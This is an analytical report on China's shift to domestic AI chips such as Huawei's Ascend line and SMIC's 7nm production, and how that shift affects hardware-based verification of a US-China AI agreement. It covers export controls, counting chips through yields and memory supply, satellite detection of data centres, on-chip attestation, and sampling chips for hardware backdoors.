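# China's domestic AI chips and the prospects for mutual hardware verification

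## China's chip drive and who decides what goes into a chip

AI chips, or accelerators, are the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. Training a leading model takes thousands of them running for months, so chips are a good place to start when checking what a country is doing with AI. For years the AI chips in Chinese data centres were mostly American designs, but Chinese companies now design most of those China buys, which changes what a foreign inspector could learn from them.

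Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will widely release a powerful new model until it has been tested for how much it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. A state that complies while the other doesn't may fall behind, so each will want to check the other's compliance, which is called verification. The party that has to show its compliance is the Prover, and the party that checks is the Verifier. In mutual verification each state is both, and each would want its inspectors to examine the other's data centres.

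The example comes from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which splits the Verifier's task in two. The first part is to check the computing that the Prover declares, confirming that the models and their outputs were produced as claimed and that the test results are genuine. The second is to look for computing that the Prover has not declared, which could take place in known data centres, in a hidden data centre, or on a large number of chips scattered across many small sites.

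Hardware could help with much of this. On-chip verification uses security features inside the AI chip, which might, for instance, log the chip's activity for later analysis. Off-chip verification uses separate devices around the chip, such as network taps or power meters. Baker and colleagues also see a role for whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary espionage. They rate on-chip verification highest for how much it reveals about what a chip is doing. But they list "untrusted suppliers" among its severe security problems, and they expect that a determined state could get round both kinds of hardware check until researchers make substantial progress.

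The supplier matters because a chip's report about itself is only as trustworthy as the chip. If a Chinese data centre uses Nvidia chips, the US government has some grounds to trust what they report, because an American company designed them, and the Chinese government has some grounds to wonder what else they report. If the data centre used Huawei chips instead, the suspicion would shift to the American side, whose inspectors would have to ask whether the designer had left a way to falsify the logs. Chinese inspectors would face the same question about Nvidia chips in American data centres whatever chips China used at home, so China's move to its own hardware changes only the inspection of Chinese data centres in a mutual arrangement.

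### The move to Chinese chips

The telecommunications company Huawei sells the best-known Chinese AI chips under the name Ascend. Cambricon is the other leading supplier, and smaller designers include Enflame, MetaX and Moore Threads. The large internet companies also design chips for their own use. Alibaba does this through its T-Head unit, and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has its own programme.

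The latest market shares come from a forecast by TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei, which *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported in June. TrendForce expected Chinese chip suppliers to take 56% of the country's AI server market in 2026, up from 46% in 2025, and the internet companies' own designs to take 23%, up from 20%. Nvidia, AMD and other foreign suppliers would have the remaining 21%, down from 34%. These figures cover only one year's market, but an inspector would have to deal with all the chips already in Chinese data centres, where Nvidia's share is presumably higher.

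The shift is due partly to American export controls and partly to Chinese orders. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the Chinese government had told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips (*China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, carried by Free Malaysia Today). Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed, or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. The report relies on two unnamed sources, who did not identify the regulators behind the order, and it was unclear whether the order covered the whole country or only certain provinces. A national order would affect many projects, because most Chinese data centres have received some state money. One of the sources said the order had stopped a private company's project in a north-western province,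 planned around Nvidia chips, before construction began.

The same story reported Nvidia's claim that its share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% in 2022 to zero. That is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's figure of 34% for foreign suppliers in 2025. Some of the gap may arise because Nvidia's figure covers one company at one moment, while TrendForce's covers all foreign suppliers over a year, but neither looks precise.

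Evidence of how officials have applied the order since then is indirect, and it suggests a policy with plenty of exceptions. By June 2026 Beijing was drafting a five-year plan, worth about $295 billion, for a national network of AI data centres. The plan called for 80% homegrown technology, which is softer than a ban (Constantin, 2026, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*). In July the AI developer Z.ai had reportedly finished a one-gigawatt data centre that runs only on domestic chips (Hsiao, 2026, *China's Z.ai reportedly powers up 1GW data center*). But a Reuters review in November found more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects designed around restricted Nvidia processors, in places from the coastal technology hubs to the far west (AsiaOne, 2026, *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects*). The total alone does not show whether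 those projects took state money, so they may not breach the directive, but they do show that the switch to domestic chips is incomplete.

Beijing has treated Nvidia's export models in the same stop-and-go way. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, making it weak enough to be allowed under American rules. In 2025 the Chinese authorities discouraged the big technology companies from buying Nvidia's advanced chips, citing security. The H200 is, by one estimate, six times as powerful as the H20. On 13 January 2026 the US Commerce Department began to consider licences to sell H200s to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes the conditions. Shipments to China may not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users.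 Sellers must identify and document who will use the chips, including remotely. The chips must pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, so that Washington can collect a 25% tariff.

Researchers cited by Tang and Tran estimated that China could buy just under a million H200s on those terms. Beijing let in far fewer. Regulators reportedly required some buyers to purchase domestic chips as well, in a "70:30" ratio, and warned companies against buying foreign chips they did not strictly need. In July the government was considering allowing in 200,000 H200s, which *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) described as less than half of what Chinese firms had requested. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that the purpose was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" and that self-sufficiency was still the goal. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent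 in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company had an American licence for up to 100,000 chips, but that most of each allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the third quarter but had stopped shipping them by mid-November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

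The latest push towards domestic chips came from the US Commerce Department, which in November tightened its limits on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Many of these companies had been renting chips there to get round the export controls. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are now moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers, four people told Reuters (*Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, AsiaOne, 2026). Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, and may move as much as half of its budget for buying and renting them. The same people doubted that domestic factories could meet the demand.

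### What Washington can require, and of whom

A government with authority over a chip's designer or exporter can tell that company what to put in the chip. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions inside an AI chip, or attached to it, that report on or limit its use. The main American attempt to require such a mechanism is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025.

The original text covered the high-performance chips that already need an export licence and left out consumer hardware. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, described two phases. Within 180 days, exporters would have to equip these chips with some means of verifying their location. Meanwhile, the Departments of Commerce and Defense would study stronger measures, such as tamper protection or a way to slow a chip down,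 and could make them compulsory within two years. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it. A company could satisfy the version before Congress in late 2026 through facility inspections, its own attestations, or location signals from the chip.

The signalling option usually measures how long a chip takes to answer a challenge from a server at a known place. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer shows that the chip is within a certain distance. Tang and Tran report that early demonstrations could locate a chip to within a few hundred miles, which is enough to tell most countries apart, though not near a border. The method assumes that the answer comes from the chip and not from another machine that the owner has put closer to the server. To ensure this, the chip needs a secret key that its owner cannot copy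 out, and the company that designs the chip has to provide it.

People disagree about whether this is practical. CSIS estimates modest costs of under $1 million to change Nvidia's firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of 100 to 500 servers. It also reports critics' objections that many data centres have little or no internet connection and that large operators rarely run every chip at once, so a chip that doesn't respond has not necessarily been smuggled. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's people told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put that in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry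 Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster's account is easy to believe because Nvidia already has location software that can indicate the country where a chip is running.

The bill is close to passing. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, Faisal (2026) reported the next day in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

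None of this applies to Huawei's Ascend chips, because Huawei is not an American exporter and no American law can require it to put a key or a location check in a chip it designs and sells in China. If more of China's computing runs on such chips, the Chip Security Act can cover less of it.

The Act might do little to help inspectors in China, even where the chips are American. As of early 2026, Nvidia's location software seemed to work only on chips of the Blackwell class, the generation after the H200. A companion bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of such chips to China for at least 18 months, and the H200s that China lawfully bought this year apparently lack the function. The law would still help to catch smuggling, which Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged to senators on the day of Scott's decision. But catching smuggled chips is a separate task from inspecting the data centres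 that China would declare under an agreement.

Location is also weak evidence for this purpose. Critics summarised by CSIS point out that a chip in Singapore might be working for an American university or for a Chinese military contractor. A rule about testing models before release depends on what the chips compute, and the Chip Security Act would leave checks that intrusive for later study. Washington is therefore mostly losing the option to demand more from chips inside China one day, since it never had a working inspection system there.

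### The H20 dispute

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden way to access or control a device. The regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could reveal their users' location or be disabled remotely. Nvidia strongly denied that the H20 contained any backdoor.

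CSIS's account of the episode mentions no technical finding behind the summons beyond those claims. The summons came two months after Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act and only weeks after the Trump administration lifted its restriction on H20 sales. Chinese officials could have sincerely worried about what Congress might make Nvidia do, and could also have seen that suspicion of the H20 gave buyers a reason to choose Ascend chips. The public record does not show which motive prompted the summons, and both may have played a part.

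### Lost leverage, or a lost objection

The usual view in Washington is that Chinese dependence on American chips is an American asset. Huang has lobbied the administration for more sales so that China's AI industry would keep needing American hardware. Tang and Tran accept that this dependence gives the United States influence, but warn that monitoring erodes it. They write that controls can "compress the period of interdependence that gives those controls leverage in the first place", because each new condition gives China another reason to rely on its own computing. CSIS reaches a similar conclusion on political grounds. Beijing used earlier export controls to justify large investments in Chinese designers such as Biren and Moore Threads, and CSIS expects it to present even limited tracking as American overreach. As a precedent, CSIS cites the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which had encryption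 keys that the US government could use and prompted European and Asian firms to market their alternatives as more private.

Both analyses concern export controls, which one state imposes. An agreement between two states would work by consent, so Washington would need Beijing to instruct Huawei, but would not need authority over the company itself. American chips could still be useful in bargaining. Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States might relax its sweeping bans if it could verify how a buyer uses exported chips, and China might accept monitoring in return for supply. That offer loses value as Chinese chips improve and become more plentiful, but it still has some. Chinese firms asked for more than twice as many H200s as Beijing was considering, and Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the November rule that "it sets everyone back in China".

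One can infer a more hopeful reading from the H20 dispute, though neither Tang and Tran nor CSIS argues for it. The regulator objected to functions that a foreign power might control. If Huawei built the mechanism, Chinese officials could examine the design, keep the keys, and make sure that it could only report and not switch the chip off. Beijing might accept that from a Chinese company after refusing something similar from Nvidia. CSIS describes a similar worry among governments friendly to the United States, which lends this some support. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter, partly because they worry about American control through its software.

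I would not put much weight on this reading without better evidence of what Beijing objects to.

The H20 case cannot settle the point, because a foreign company had designed the chip and a foreign government also stood to receive the information. China may dislike the disclosure itself, and Washington would learn the same things from a log of activity in Chinese data centres whoever had designed the logging. Chinese control of the design and keys might make a Huawei mechanism acceptable to Beijing, but it would also make Huawei an untrusted supplier in Baker and colleagues' sense. American inspectors would have only a rival's assurance that the rival's chip contained nothing hidden, much as the Cyberspace Administration had with the H20. The mechanism would be useful to them only if they could examine the chip themselves.

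## Counting the chips that China makes

Inspectors need to know how many AI chips China has in total. Even if American inspectors could perfectly monitor every chip that China declared, China could still break the rules if it had another 100,000 chips that it hadn't declared. Koopmanschap and Barten argue in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, that a regime that cannot find hidden data centres monitors only the computing that states choose to show it. Inspectors would also need the total for any later check that compares declared work with what the known chips could have done.

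It is easiest to start counting at the factory, because factories are much harder to hide than the chips they make. Inspectors would have to find every factory, or fab, that can make AI chips. They would audit how many silicon wafers each fab processed and how many working dies (individual pieces of patterned silicon) it cut from them. They would then follow the dies to the plants that package them with memory, and record every finished chip's serial number and location in a register. Last, they would add the chips that existed before counting began. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if production tracking works, inspectors need to search for hidden stock only once, when the agreement starts, because no new chips can leak out afterwards.

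### SMIC and its yield

The list of fabs looks short. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) describes SMIC as China's only 7-nanometre-class foundry, or company that makes chips to other companies' designs. ("7-nanometre" names a manufacturing generation and no longer measures anything on the chip.) SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) treats that capacity as a more immediate limit than design skill. But in 2025 The Decoder reported an estimate that Huawei's own plants could match or overtake SMIC's capacity within a year. James's description suggests that this has not happened, but inspectors would want to visit Huawei's plants before leaving them off the list.

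Leading fabs elsewhere print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes and that export controls keep out of China. SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet machines, whose longer wavelength cannot print such closely spaced lines in one exposure. SMIC therefore builds up a layer in several passes, each filling gaps left by the last. Every pass takes machine time and adds another chance of defects or misalignment. The results are better than many people expected. *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (Shilov, 2026) reports that SMIC's newest process, N+3, packs transistors about as densely as an EUV process from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, though it does not match modern processes in speed or efficiency. The research group Epoch AI estimates that N+3 is half as dense as the TSMC process that Nvidia's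 next chips will use.

Extra defects matter most for large dies. Yield is the share of dies that work, and if defects fall evenly across the wafer, it shrinks exponentially with area: *Y* = e^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of defects per unit area and *A* is the die's area. In Epoch AI's example, a phone chip of 137 square millimetres yields 70%. An 800-square-millimetre AI die with the same defect density would yield only 12%. The same formula gives about 18% for a die of 665 square millimetres, as in Huawei's Ascend 910C, and about 35% for one of 400 square millimetres, as in the newer Ascend 950. Each chip contains two dies, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them to improve the yield.

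In March 2026, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* predicted that low yields would make SMIC's N+3 process unworkable for large AI chips. That was too pessimistic, since Huawei makes the 950 on N+3, according to Epoch AI. But SMIC's yield on those dies is not public.

### Following 10,000 wafers

An invented example shows why inspectors would need the real figure. It starts with 10,000 wafers, each with 80 candidate dies, which is about how many fit at the 910C's die size. Each finished chip needs two dies and, like the 910C, 128 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes in stacks that sit beside the processor. If each stack holds 16 gigabytes, a chip needs eight stacks.

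| Yield | Good dies | Two-die chips | Memory stacks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 240,000 | 120,000 | 960,000 |
| 40% | 320,000 | 160,000 | 1,280,000 |

If the fab reported a yield of 30% but achieved 40%, it would have enough dies for 40,000 undeclared chips, and its reported wafer count would still be correct. If those chips performed as well as the 910C, they would equal about 30,000 of Nvidia's H100, the 2022 chip that analysts use as a common unit.

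To audit the yield, inspectors could start with the fab's own test data, since fabs normally test every die before cutting the wafer. A dishonest fab could mark good dies as failures and take them out with the scrap, so inspectors would have to retest a random sample of the rejects and watch the fab destroy the rest. They would also have to agree on what counts as a good die, because a designer can often switch off a few faulty cores and sell the die in a weaker chip.

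Memory records would put a tighter limit on the number of undeclared chips. If memory makers and packaging plants could account for deliveries of one million stacks, that would be enough for 125,000 chips, so at most 5,000 could be undeclared, whatever the fab's yield. The other good dies might be in a warehouse waiting for memory, and inspectors would have to look for them there. Packaging also has losses, which a plant could exaggerate just as a fab could. A plant that assembled 120,000 chips and claimed to lose 20% of them, when it really lost 10%, could hide 12,000 working chips.

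The memory check works only on chips that use HBM. Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions, and Epoch AI thinks the 950PR probably uses something closer to LPDDR, an ordinary kind of memory found in phones and laptops. Chinese factories make so much LPDDR that inspectors could learn little about the number of AI chips from its deliveries. To count 950PRs, they would have to rely on the yield audit and the packaging records.

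### How many Ascends there are

For now, outsiders have to estimate how many chips China makes. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, put Ascend shipments at 507,000 in 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI estimates 800,000 for 2025, and its median for 2026 is 1.5 million, the same number that Huawei reportedly expects to ship. Epoch AI takes some of its memory figures from SemiAnalysis, so the agreement between their estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

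Epoch AI builds its 2026 figure from the memory supply, which it considers the main limit on Huawei's output. Export controls bar China from buying the latest HBM from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The Chinese makers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC, are only starting to produce it in volume, and could supply enough for about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips. Another 750,000 are 950PRs, which don't need HBM. About 80,000 more use smuggled memory, and the remaining 430,000 are 910Cs that use foreign memory bought before the controls or smuggled in 2025.

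The calculation behind that last group resembles what an inspector would do. Epoch AI starts with the 13 million stacks that Chinese firms had bought by the end of 2024 and assumes that 80% went to Huawei. It subtracts what Huawei's chips had used by the end of 2025, allowing for packaging losses, and finds enough left for 280,000 910Cs. If Huawei's share was 90%, there would be enough for about 410,000. Epoch AI then adds 150,000 chips for smuggled memory. It infers this quantity from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls this part of the estimate "highly speculative".

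Epoch AI estimates that the 1.5 million chips have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what it expects Nvidia to produce this year. Even at the edges of its confidence intervals, the share reaches only 6%. Memory should become less scarce as CXMT expands. Inspectors would then no longer be able to use the memory shortage as a convenient upper limit on the number of chips, and would have to audit CXMT's yield as carefully as SMIC's.

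The chips will also change. On 17 September 2026 Huawei said it would launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). The 960DT, the training version, is three quarters ahead of the earlier schedule, though Huawei admitted that supply cannot keep up with demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). The Ascend 970 should follow in 2028. Huawei has also raised the price of the 950DT, the HBM version of the 950, by 60% because components were short, according to the Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Each new model may change the size or number of the dies, or the memory, and inspectors would then have to redo their calculations.

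Huawei says it has shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", systems of many linked chips, to over 370 customers, but not how many chips each one holds. If each had 384, like the system it introduced last year, the total would be more than 384,000 chips.

### Chokepoints, old and new

Koopmanschap and Barten think production tracking is feasible because few companies make the essential parts. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates their packaging, ASML alone sells EUV machines, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. Those companies would be good places for Chinese inspectors to count American chips, if Taiwan and South Korea agreed.

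A wholly Chinese supply chain would avoid all these chokepoints. SMIC replaces TSMC and makes chips without EUV, CXMT and XMC replace the three memory makers, and China has large packaging firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian. China does not yet have a complete domestic supply chain, since most of this year's HBM-equipped Ascends depend on foreign memory. But Chinese policy is moving toward one, and the order to state-funded data centres to use domestic chips adds to the demand.

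The Chinese supply chain is also concentrated, with one foundry and one main memory maker that are no harder to find than their foreign counterparts. Koopmanschap and Barten's argument that nobody can yet build a secret fab for frontier AI chips may apply even more strongly to China, because printing each layer in several passes takes more machine time and a hidden fab would need more machines for the same output. Many of China's deep-ultraviolet machines came from ASML, so inspectors could use its sales records to list places to visit without relying on Beijing. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chip-making equipment alongside chips, which would keep such a list up to date.

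If Beijing admitted inspectors, a few large Chinese fabs should be about as easy to watch physically as TSMC's, but their paperwork would be harder to trust. The foreign suppliers answer to several governments and sell to competing customers, so a false entry in one company's books would probably contradict another's. SMIC, CXMT and Huawei all answer to the state under inspection, which could order them to keep matching false books, so inspectors would need to count wafers and test dies themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten say they do not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. In concluding that tracking is feasible, they therefore assume much of what an American inspector in Shanghai would have to establish.

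Beijing would also have a good reason to refuse. An accurate yield figure would show Washington how well its export controls were working, and a list of SMIC's suppliers would help it choose what to restrict next.

### Stock that the fabs never recorded

Even a flawless audit of SMIC would have missed much of Huawei's past output. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around the export controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through an intermediary, Sophgo. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million TSMC-made dies, enough for 1.45 million two-die chips, The Decoder reports. A teardown of the 910C revealed TSMC dies and Korean memory.

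It is hard to say how many of those dies remain. SemiAnalysis expected the stock to run out by about mid-2026. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 single-die 910Bs by the end of March 2026. Those chips contain about 2.4 million dies, some of which SMIC made. Packaging losses could account for the rest of the TSMC dies, or Huawei could still have several hundred thousand in storage. TSMC's shipping records would show how many wafers went to Sophgo, but only Huawei's records and warehouses could show what happened to them.

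Smuggled Nvidia chips are a different problem because they are on record, but in the wrong country. A register could list a chip in a Malaysian data centre while it runs in China. The Straits Times describes the flow of Nvidia's most advanced chips into China as "modest". In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose tracing a random sample of chips through every document from the manufacturer to the final data centre, then checking serial numbers on site. They concede that companies can forge documents. On-site checks can also fail. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers already sent to China, with copied labels and serial-number stickers, while one of the men posed as an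 assistant from a local law firm.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that inspectors check that the equipment works. They also suggest asking owners at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips, which an owner who had only the sticker could not do. Both methods would work for Ascends, but neither would find a chip that nobody had registered, and China might be reluctant to declare its smuggled chips unless the agreement promised not to punish the buyers.

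### Looking for the buildings

Inspectors could also estimate production from the number of chips in data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China, but not to a specific owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for worldwide. However, identifying a chip's owner does not show which building the chip is in, and Epoch AI had located facilities holding only 15% of the total.

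Satellites can find large data centres. Cottier and Bye inferred the power supply of Huawei's campus at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, from the size and number of its rooftop cooling units. Blurred fan blades and water vapour showed which buildings were running. Cottier and Bye estimated that about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs were operating, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, although Horinger is probably among the largest in China. Epoch AI's record of the site, *Huawei Horinger*, dates the land clearing to October 2023 and the first working building to June 2025, so an observer had well over a year's notice.

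The count is much less certain than the location. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, which is wide enough that all 40,000 undeclared chips from the wafer example could go unnoticed. The estimate is also not an independent check on production, because Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales to decide which chips were in the racks. Inspectors inside the building could avoid both problems by counting the chips.

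Satellites may miss smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Below that, a data centre's cooling equipment starts to look like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. The limit comes from a single analysis, in which a program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed four smaller ones. It also assumes that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. If someone were, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

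Huawei's weaker chips are somewhat harder to hide. Horinger uses 170 megawatts for its 81,000 H100-equivalents, about twice as much power per unit of computing as Koopmanschap and Barten assume for Nvidia's chips. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site holds fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents. The 40,000 chips in the wafer example would need about 60 megawatts, so China would have to spread them over at least seven sites to keep each below the limit. Splitting them up would make it harder to train one large model, though less so as training methods come to need less communication between sites. It would hardly hinder running many copies of a finished model.

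## Deciding whether a Chinese-designed chip can report on itself

With a complete register of China's chips, inspectors would know where each chip was, but not whether it had trained an untested model. The most direct way to find out is on-chip verification, in which chips keep records of their own work. Many processors already have the necessary security features in some form.

### How a chip would report

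Suppose a Chinese developer trains a model on Ascend chips under the agreement to test models before release. In the scheme that Baker and colleagues outline, the checks begin when the chips start up. Secure boot is meant to ensure that a chip runs only approved system software (its firmware and operating system). The chip checks the software's digital signature and runs the software only if the signature is valid. System software controls what the chip does from then on, so the two governments could approve a version that keeps records. Secure boot would stop the developer from replacing it with one that doesn't.

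The chip also needs a private key, a secret number it uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a message came from that chip and has not been changed since. As with location checks, a signature proves nothing if the chip's owner can copy the key.

When loading a job, the developer declares whether it will train a model or run one, and where in memory the data and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) will be. The system software compares this declaration with what the chip does and signs a record of the job, called a workload certificate. Checking only the cluster's output would not be enough, because a developer could disguise the weights of a forbidden model as harmless output. Baker and colleagues list the detection of such disguises as an unsolved problem.

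A developer might also hand over nine accurate certificates and delete the tenth. To prevent this, the chip could count its certificates in storage that nobody can reset. Inspectors would send the chip a random number to sign together with the count, so that the developer couldn't reuse an old answer. Certificates could also record how much chip time each job took, and the inspectors would check that the hours added up.

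The inspectors want to hide their test questions so that the developer can't train the model to pass, and the developer wants to hide the model's weights. Confidential Computing, a hardware feature, could satisfy both. Each side encrypts its material and releases it only to a particular chip running a program that both have read in advance. The chip keeps the data from whoever operates the machine and signs the result. If the program can output only "pass" or "fail", the inspectors have little opportunity to steal the weights. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a version of this in a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-software group.

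### What Huawei has built

Baker and colleagues list Huawei, along with Nvidia, Google and Graphcore, among the designers that have implemented or announced some version of Confidential Computing. They cite 2024 work by Aritra Dhar and others at Huawei's research centre in Zurich. A later version of that work, *GuardAIn* by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, describes a working prototype, an Ascend 910A with firmware modified to protect a model and a user's data from the cloud company that runs the computer.

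When the modified chip starts, it computes a digital fingerprint of its firmware and signs the fingerprint, so people elsewhere can check which version is running. It receives the model and the data encrypted. Before decrypting them, it blocks the host computer's access to the chip's memory, and it restores access only after encrypting the result. It also checks the planned sequence of operations against a signed list, because a malicious host could insert an instruction to copy the weights out.

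These protections cause little slowdown. When Dhar and colleagues ran Meta's Llama models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, responses generally took less than 0.1% longer, although the models took noticeably longer to load. A much smaller model slowed by 16% on short inputs. In training, a language model with 162 million parameters slowed by 0.16%, and an image-recognition network slowed even less.

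The prototype protects work on only one chip, and a single 910A can't load a 70-billion-parameter model. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Dhar and colleagues say that most ways of dividing a model among chips would require significant changes to the prototype's design, partly because the chips would have to encrypt everything they sent each other. The link between 910As carries 60 gigabytes a second, while the prototype encrypts 6.1 gigabytes a second at best. Closing that gap would take a new chip with dedicated encryption circuits.

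Huawei launched the original Ascend 910 in 2019 (Huawei, 2025) and has brought out several chips since. *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes a card built around one of them, the 950PR. A research prototype on the 910A is poor evidence of what the 950PR can do, so inspectors would have to ask Huawei which security features the newer chip includes.

Huawei gives more detail about its Kunpeng general-purpose CPUs. Its product documentation page *Hardware RoT* lists secure boot, a built-in security module, and a root key that Huawei programs into fuses on the chip. Huawei says the newer Kunpeng 950 can run confidential virtual machines and prove remotely that they are genuine. The CPUs matter because they give the AI chips their instructions, and Baker and colleagues' scheme needs secure boot on both. The Kunpeng features also suggest that Huawei has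 the skill to put similar ones in its Ascends, though giving American inspectors a reason to believe what the chips reported would be harder.

### When the designer is a suspect

GuardAIn protects against a dishonest cloud company and assumes that the chip itself is sound. Dhar and colleagues argue that an attacker can't imitate an Ascend in software because the attacker doesn't have the chip's private key, and they rely on Huawei's signature to show that the firmware is genuine. Neither argument works if the attacker is the Chinese government and Huawei cooperates with it. If Huawei had kept a copy of the key, a computer anywhere could sign false certificates in the name of a real chip. Or the real chip could start up with firmware that Huawei had properly signed but that left certain jobs out of the record.

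Baker and colleagues note that hardware security researchers often distrust the factory but less often the designer. A designer that suspects its factory can compare the finished chip with its own design files. American inspectors would have no design files of their own, and the designer (Huawei), the manufacturer (SMIC) and the data centre's operator might all be helping to deceive them.

They would therefore begin by asking Huawei for the design, then check that the chips matched it. The standard method is delayering, in which a laboratory removes a chip's layers one at a time, photographs each with an electron microscope, and reconstructs the circuit from the images. Chip companies already do this to investigate failures and in intellectual property disputes. It is slow because a modern chip has up to 100 layers, with features a few nanometres across. Baker and colleagues suggest stripping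 many copies of the chip to different depths and imaging them in parallel, or imaging only the part that handles security.

Delayering destroys the chip, so inspectors could examine only a sample. If a fraction *f* of the chips differ from the design and inspectors choose *n* chips at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. The table shows how many chips they would need to delayer for a fleet of 1.5 million Ascends, Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

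| Share altered | Altered chips in a fleet of 1.5 million | Samples needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 150,000 | 29 |
| 1% | 15,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,500 | 2,995 |

The required sample size depends on the share of altered chips and hardly at all on the size of the fleet, so inspectors could test for a 1% share by destroying about one chip in 5,000. They would have to pick the chips themselves from working data centres, since Huawei could supply only clean ones. If the laboratory missed half of the alterations, inspectors would need a larger sample, about 600 chips, for the same 95% chance of finding one.

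Sampling suits a rule about large training runs, because a cheat would need to alter thousands of chips to hide such a run. It is nearly useless when a cheat needs only one altered chip, for example to leak the inspectors' secret test questions. If one chip in a fleet of 100,000 was altered, inspectors would have to inspect, and so destroy, 95,000 chips to have a 95% chance of finding it. It would be more practical to pick the chip that runs the test at random, at the last minute.

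A larger sample doesn't help inspectors find a backdoor in the design, because every chip contains it. If they don't recognise it in the first chip they open, they won't recognise it in the 300th. Comparing the chip with Huawei's files won't expose it either, because the two match.

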